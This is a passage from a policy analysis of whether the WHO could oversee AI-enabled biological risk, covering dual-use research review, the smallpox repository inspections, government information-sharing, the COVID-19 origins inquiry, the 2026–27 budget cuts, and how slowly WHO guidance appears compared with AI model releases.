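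Oversight has two tiers. An institutional committee reviews risky work first, and a national regulator supervises the most dangerous material and research. Under WHO's criteria, work may be high-consequence and needs a risk assessment if any of three things is true: it will use or produce material with any of eleven dangerous traits, such as resistance to treatment or an ability to evade tests; someone could misuse the knowledge or technology it generates; or a release of the material or information would endanger people, animals, plants or the environment.

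Taken literally, these questions would cover much ordinary work, because almost any human pathogen would endanger people if it escaped. A hospital laboratory that grows common bacteria would have to answer yes. Committees will need to identify the serious cases, and WHO provides an assessment template for this.

The second question is the useful one for AI because it covers data and methods as well as microbes. A scientist who designs a worrying protein on a computer could therefore come before the committee without handling a pathogen. However, the committee has authority only within its institution. An AI company with no laboratory may have no such committee, and a person working at home with an open model has none.

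In a short section of this guidance on AI, WHO warned that the protein language models that help to find new medicines could also help to develop toxic compounds, and that AI could make it easier to synthesise dangerous viruses or more transmissible strains. It concluded that developers should build AI models in ways that do not increase these risks, but did not explain how to do this or who should check. Still, WHO recognised a biological danger here that it had not recognised in its long guidance on LMMs six months earlier.

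In May 2024 the Health Assembly endorsed a resolution on managing biological risk in laboratories. According to the International Federation of Biosafety Associations, it covers both accidental and intentional releases. Under the resolution, governments should update their national plans and train staff, and WHO should help them, monitor developments and convene discussions to develop standards. This request from governments gives WHO a better basis for setting standards for laboratories than for AI models. In September 2025 WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office prepared a follow-up resolution for the region's governments, *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* (2025).

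The biosecurity guidance also shows that rival governments can still cooperate on pathogens. The US Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for it, and the advisers who drafted it included a scientist from Vector, a Russian state laboratory that holds one of the world's two declared stocks of smallpox virus.

### Smallpox and the nearest thing to inspection

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories destroyed their samples of variola, the virus that causes it, or sent them to one of two repositories, which are now at Vector, in Siberia, and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The danger of leaving the virus in ordinary laboratories had become clear in 1978, when a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England caught smallpox at work and died.

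Scientists at either repository who want to use the live virus submit their plans to a WHO advisory committee, which considers whether the work is necessary for public health, for example to develop a treatment or a test. WHO also inspects the safety and security of both sites, normally every two years. In 2007 the Assembly asked WHO to publish the inspection reports after removing sensitive details. Under WHO's rules, no other laboratory should hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome, so the rules cover pieces of DNA as well as the virus.

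This is more than WHO does for any other pathogen, but it isn't enforcement. The Assembly called in the 1990s for the last stocks to be destroyed and has repeatedly postponed it, largely because the United States and Russia wanted to keep theirs for research. The item was still on the agenda in April 2025, when the Director-General reported to the Assembly (WHO, *Progress reports*, 2025). WHO can inspect the two laboratories because both governments allow it, but it cannot make either of them give up the virus.

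The arrangement works because the task is unusually narrow. An inspection of AI models would be very different.

| | Smallpox virus | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | One virus, which a laboratory test can identify | A dangerous ability that specialists have trouble defining |
| Where it is | Two declared sites | Company data centres, and any computer with a copy of an open model |
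| Who has to agree | Two governments | Developers, and the government of each country where they work |
| Who has a good reason to use it | A few research teams | Millions of people and businesses |
| How quickly it changes | Hardly at all in a freezer | New versions within months |

The number of sites may be the easiest of these differences to overcome. Only a few companies, most of them American, develop the strongest models, so inspectors could in principle visit them all, though an open model has no single site to inspect. Consent is harder to get because the companies compete with one another and their governments treat AI as a strategic asset. Governments gave up very little when they handed over their smallpox samples, since nobody wanted the disease back, whereas AI developers would be opening up their most valuable product to inspection.

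A government's consent can also weaken after it is given. Since the United States withdrew from WHO, the organization's inspections in Atlanta have depended on the consent of a government that no longer considers itself a member.

The inspection system has gaps even when both hosts cooperate. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of variola in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland, a site WHO had no reason to inspect. Three years later Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a company. Variola's genome is public too, so a capable team could try to recreate the virus without access to either official stock, and AI could make this easier. Checks on DNA orders would do more to prevent that than another inspection in Atlanta or Siberia.

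### Links with the AI-for-health programme

Some WHO staff have worked on both dual-use research and medical AI. The Research for Health department produced the 2022 framework with advice from staff including Andreas Reis, who chaired the AI focus group's work on ethics. Rohit Malpani, who worked on WHO's AI ethics guidance, contributed to the laboratory biosecurity guidance. Reis and Anna Laura Ross, who directed the preparation of the framework, also co-wrote *Oversight of Dual-Use Research* (Guraiib, Ross and colleagues, 2024), which considers whether ethics committees could help to oversee such research.

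WHO drew on its 2021 AI guidance for the framework and quoted a passage on how to weigh conflicting ethical principles. The paper on AI in drug development refers readers to the framework for advice on misuse. These links mostly concern ethical method, and the framework does not explain how to test a model for dangerous biological abilities.

WHO's work on AI and its work on pathogens draw on almost entirely separate outside experts, and nobody belongs to both the expert group on AI ethics and the advisory group on dual-use research. There is more overlap within the work on pathogens. Stuart Blacksell, of Oxford University, helped to edit the laboratory guidance and sits on the dual-use group, and several other members of that group worked on the framework.

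So the two programmes run separately, though a few staff know both. This weakens the case for extending WHO's AI work to biological misuse, because the people who understand misuse are not in the AI programme. It also makes the LMM guidance's omission of misuse harder to excuse, since colleagues who knew the subject had already published a framework on it.

WHO could bring its AI and dual-use work closer together at little expense by appointing people who test AI models to the dual-use group and having that group read its AI guidance in draft. One member of the group, David Ulaeto, is a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory and would probably have noticed that the drug development paper wrongly called toxic chemicals biological weapons.

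## Information, neutrality, money and speed

Appointing AI model testers to WHO's dual-use group would add expertise the group lacks, but the testers could judge only what companies and governments let them see. Governments do not always tell WHO what it needs to know, even when the IHR require them to.

### What governments tell WHO

According to *Global public health intelligence*, an account of WHO's methods, WHO can check a rumour of an outbreak by asking national authorities, other UN agencies and its own offices, which cover 147 countries, territories and areas. If it sends a formal request to the national office that handles IHR messages, the country has 24 hours to give a first reply.

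WHO made 13 such requests in its Western Pacific region, one of six, between September 2006 and January 2017. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* found evidence of a reply within 24 hours in eight cases. The sample is small, and late replies may still have been useful. Over the same period, WHO's regional office helped with or was copied on messages between national offices about 273 events. Most were routine, such as tracing the contacts of a traveller with tuberculosis, and governments seem to share information readily when it isn't embarrassing to anyone.

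National offices can also pass on only what they know. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, written soon after governments adopted the current regulations, predicted that the speed of reporting would depend more on local officials than on national ones. This mattered in Wuhan, where local authorities suppressed the first reports of an unusual pneumonia, according to Himmel and Frey's *SARS-CoV-2* (2022).

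### The search for the origin of COVID-19

WHO took part in two missions to China in January and February 2020, which dealt with controlling the disease rather than finding its source. In May the IHR Emergency Committee recommended a joint investigation into the virus's origin. It ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, starting eight months after the recommendation and more than a year after the first reported cases.

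Chinese and international experts conducted that study together and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Critics replied that the team lacked firm enough data to say so, and WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the investigations had to continue. Himmel and Frey point out that no independent team had carried out a forensic investigation and no international guidelines for one existed.

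WHO then turned to a panel of outside scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). After its first report in June 2022, SAGO examined genetic data from the Wuhan market that China's disease-control agency had released. In WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the panel said the data were further evidence that animals able to catch the virus had been at the market, but could not show that those animals had infected anyone.

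The panel's second report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), came out on 27 June. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan, and information on work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but received none of these. The panel concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, said the panel had been unable to investigate or exclude a laboratory accident.

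Germany and the United States, like China, withheld information. Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive* reports that the panel and WHO asked both countries about unpublished intelligence work that the press had already described, and received no information. Venter thought the intelligence claims the panel had seen were mostly speculative, which suggests the missing reports might not have settled much, but neither government let WHO judge that for itself.

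The panel had trouble agreeing on a report. According to Global News, Tedros told reporters that one member had resigned and three had asked for their names to be removed. He said some disagreement was to be expected.

COVID-19 is an extreme case, because a government that turned out to be responsible would face blame for millions of deaths. An AI company that shared the results of a routine safety test would risk much less. But China withheld records for five years despite a legal duty to cooperate with WHO on outbreaks, and a company has no duty to tell WHO anything.

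### Why test results might stay secret

A company that finds its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus has good reasons to keep the details from WHO. The details could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it, become evidence in a lawsuit, or help a competitor. WHO answers to 194 governments, some of which are rivals of the company's home country. WHO is also meant to warn other states about serious outbreaks, and a company might expect it to warn them about a dangerous model too.

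Security agencies have other reasons to withhold test results, which can reveal which attacks an agency considers feasible and where its country's defences are weak. Governments are secretive even about less sensitive matters. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, note that the UN keeps confidential the names and nationalities of the experts it could send to investigate an attack, partly because some governments asked it to. Those governments are unlikely to give an international health agency a list of ways AI could help an attacker.

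WHO can often learn about an outbreak even when a government is reluctant to share information, because journalists, doctors and its own country offices hear about it too. But hardly anyone outside the company developing an unreleased AI model knows what it can do. WHO or its contractors could download and test open models without asking permission, though.

Companies might still agree to send WHO a short notice naming the model, the kind of help it gave and what the company did about it. The five cases Anthropic made public in September 2026 show that at least one company will describe misuse in outline. Such notices would help a body that collects reports, but not a tester who wants to check the company's conclusions. If sharing is voluntary, the companies with the most worrying results have the strongest reason to withhold them.

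### Investigating an attack and treating its victims

If someone used a biological weapon, some people would come to the affected country to treat the sick and others to find out who did it. WHO tries to limit itself to treating the sick.

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is the only international means of investigating alleged use of biological weapons, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. An investigation does not need the Security Council's approval. The Mechanism has no standing team, and the UN draws on lists of people and laboratories nominated by governments. In November 2024, the lists held more than 600 field experts, 129 consultants and 92 laboratories.

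WHO has signed a memorandum of understanding with the UN to support these investigations. It states in *Deliberate events* (2024), a fact sheet on malicious releases, that it has no mandate to lead or take part in investigations, though it may support other bodies. On a separate page with the same title, WHO adds that it can join the UN mechanism "in very specific cases". WHO's September 2024 guidance on studying the origins of outbreaks explicitly excludes deliberate releases.

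The separation has not always been complete. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025) counts three missions under the mechanism, all to investigate chemical weapons. WHO staff served on the most recent, in Syria in 2013, which found that chemical weapons had been used in four of the seven incidents it examined. Under the UN's rules a team should leave within 48 hours of the decision to investigate, but in Syria the process took five months. WHO had a more typical role while Syria's chemical arsenal was being dismantled. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission, which oversaw the disarmament, reported that WHO worked on protective equipment, emergency decontamination and clinical care in hospitals.

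A 2022 exercise in Berlin shows why the two jobs are hard to keep apart in a biological case. Nineteen experts from 16 countries spent ten days investigating a fictional outbreak of drug-resistant plague among refugees, which the affected country blamed on its neighbour. In a real outbreak, doctors would need to know which drugs still worked and investigators would need to know where the strain came from, so both might want the same samples and talk to the same patients. If WHO helped the laboratory identify the strain, the results could also be used as evidence against the neighbour.

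### Would a security role make governments hide outbreaks?

Advocates of confining WHO to medical AI fear that a government with an unexplained outbreak would report it late if it expected WHO to look for a weapon. The fear is plausible because outbreaks already raise suspicions of deliberate release. Brackmann and colleagues describe such suspicions about an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Poland, near the war in Ukraine. Local health agencies investigated both and found natural causes. A country in Poland's position needs outsiders to believe its doctors, and outsiders may trust them less if WHO appears to be gathering intelligence.

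Governments still work with WHO even though it already deals with deliberate attacks. Its Biosecurity and Health Security Protection unit trains front-line responders and helps countries prepare for attacks. WHO and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) also lead a UN working group on biological risk, which has 30 member organisations. According to WHO's *Strengthening the global health-security interface*, the biosecurity unit also assesses what new technology means for health security, so AI would fit its existing brief.

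Neither side can prove its case, because there is no record of the reports that governments chose not to make. The Syria mission does not settle the question, since it investigated chemicals rather than an infection. Wuhan supports the reply a little, because officials there suppressed information early on, before the world was debating a laboratory leak. They evidently had other motives, and keeping WHO out of security work would not have removed them.

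The reply is strong for the work WHO already does, since a health ministry has little to fear from advice on preparing for an AI-designed virus. It is weaker for new tasks that involve naming a model or a user. Only a few countries produce the leading AI models, so if WHO announced that a particular model could help people make a pathogen, the model's home government might take it as an accusation. Passing on a user's name would be worse, because WHO would be helping to identify a suspect.

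Some governments already dispute who should control investigations of alleged biological attacks. Russia has tried since 2020 to change the UN mechanism. Its first proposal would have put such allegations under the BWC alone, where the Security Council's permanent members could block an inquiry. Governments rejected it by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. If WHO handled allegations about AI, it would be drawn into the same dispute.

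A proposal from NTI could protect WHO by having a separate team in the UN Secretary-General's office take over the question of origin if WHO's first enquiries left the source of a serious outbreak unclear. This would fill a current gap, where an outbreak looks odd but nobody has enough evidence to allege an attack. Jakob and colleagues think the plan's politics and funding need more discussion. Governments could divide the work on AI in the same way, with WHO reporting the health danger and another body deciding who was responsible.

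### The 2026–27 budget

WHO's two-year base budget, which pays for most of its ordinary work, is $4.2 billion for 2026–27, 21% less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. In May, Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* that WHO still lacked $420 million of the $4.2 billion and that its separate emergency budget was $553 million short. Together, these gaps probably explain the shortfall of nearly $1 billion given in Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*.

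The American withdrawal caused most of the damage to WHO's finances. The United States had provided roughly 18% of WHO's money, according to Modern Diplomacy's *WHO to Cut Over 2,000 Jobs by Mid-2026 Amid Funding Gap* (2025), and it stopped paying its dues and voluntary contributions. The United States accounts for about three quarters of the $184 million in unpaid 2025 dues, although 46 other countries were also late.

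WHO expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,030 by June 2026, so the usual figure of about 8,000 is probably out of date. By mid-March 2026, 2,507 people had left, about half of them because WHO had abolished their posts. WHO also cut its headquarters departments from 67 to 36. Tedros expected about 600 people to leave headquarters, according to Devex's *WHO anticipates losing some 600 staff in Geneva*.

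The cuts at headquarters matter most for AI, because WHO writes its global guidance there. Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* reports that headquarters is losing 16% of its budget, a larger cut than in the regional and country offices. The paper favors the opposite, a lean WHO that concentrates on worldwide tasks such as health security and leaves more of the local work to others. On that view, work on AI and pathogens is the kind of work WHO should protect. But poorer countries, which also have votes, warned at the May Assembly against losing WHO's technical help at national level.

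Most of WHO's remaining money is tied to particular purposes. Its revenue in 2025 was $3.1 billion, of which $2.6 billion came from voluntary contributions. Donors put $2.5 billion of that towards the programme budget and earmarked all but 8% for specific projects. That 8%, about $200 million, is available for everything WHO itself considers urgent or neglected, though some of it is still tied to a broad theme. Governments agreed in 2022 that dues should rise to half of the base budget by 2030–31, but in 2024–25 dues covered only 17%.

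These headline figures do not show what WHO spends on AI or biosecurity, but it has relied on outside support for such work. Germany funded the hub in Berlin, the US Defense Department paid for the laboratory biosecurity guidance, and the joint AI programme has depended on foundations and volunteers. New work on AI-enabled biological risk would probably need a donor as well. The most likely donors include governments with their own AI industries, and a test programme funded by one of them would look biased if it found fault with another country's models.

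Advice need not cost much. The estimated cost of the precision medicine resolution, $2.98 million, is less than 0.1 per cent of WHO's base budget. A similar sum might pay for a few expert meetings and guidance on AI and pathogens. Testing would cost more because WHO would need laboratories, secure computers and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

WHO has also been moving away from work of that kind. In its restructuring, it gave up direct scientific leadership of some clinical trial platforms, including those for tuberculosis, but kept its role in setting standards for trials. It would be odd for WHO to start running trials of AI models just after it stopped leading trials in a disease it has worked on for decades.

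Any new task would also compete with emergencies. In May 2026, one of the world's worst Ebola outbreaks was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, while WHO's fund for the first days of an outbreak held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. Britain told the Executive Board that the emergencies programme did not have enough money. *The World Health Organization* (2021), a background study for the Independent Panel's review of the COVID-19 response, had already concluded that WHO's mandate is too broad for it to do all its main jobs equally well.

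WHO's finances may have stabilised. In September 2026 Tedros said that WHO was not in crisis and that there would be no new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). In May, the Center for Global Development had expected more cuts because WHO spent 10% more than it received in 2025. Even if Tedros is right, stable funding at the lower level leaves little money for a large new programme.

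### WHO's guidance and the pace of AI models

The first global report on AI for health came out in June 2021 after eighteen months of deliberation. OpenAI released GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020, about six months into the deliberation.

The LMM guidance was quicker, but the models were changing faster too.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
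| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude 2 |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo |
| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini |
| 18 January 2024 | WHO publishes its guidance on LMMs |

WHO took 414 days, or about thirteen and a half months, to respond to ChatGPT. Its experts did not start writing on the first day, so drafting took less time, but anyone who needs the advice has to wait for the whole process. Anthropic released Claude 2 only four months after Claude.

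If the Assembly of May 2027 asked WHO for guidance on AI models that help people work with pathogens, and WHO took as long as it did for LMMs, the guidance would appear in early July 2028. In 2025 Anthropic released three versions of its largest public model, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, on 22 May, 5 August and 24 November, an average of 93 days apart. At that pace, one company would release four more versions before WHO published its guidance. Companies have released models at least as quickly in 2026.

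This delay would matter most if WHO tested models, because a finding that arrives a year later describes a model that most people no longer use. An old result could still matter for an open model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A system for collecting reports mainly needs to be fast once it is running. Governments might take years to agree on who reports what, but a duty officer could then pass on a warning the same day. WHO already passes on outbreak warnings this way, although it would need money for the officer.

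Some standards would stay useful longer than others. A rule requiring every trial report to state whether the model's safeguards were on would last for years, but a pass mark on a particular biology test could become useless within months if new models all exceed it. WHO could publish the lasting rules itself and let a small technical group update the pass marks, much as negotiators have considered a regularly updated list of pathogens for the pandemic annex.

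Advice to laboratories goes out of date most slowly, so a year's delay in giving it does limited harm. WHO wrote its framework on dual-use research in 2022, before ChatGPT, and a review committee can still use its questions today because they concern what an experiment would do to a microbe. Advice on what a particular chatbot can do would be out of date by the time WHO had translated it.

WHO carries out its smallpox inspections every two years. An inspector who checked AI models on that schedule would miss most of the versions released. A company's locks, staff checks and rules on who may copy a model change more slowly, so an inspector could check those less often than the models.
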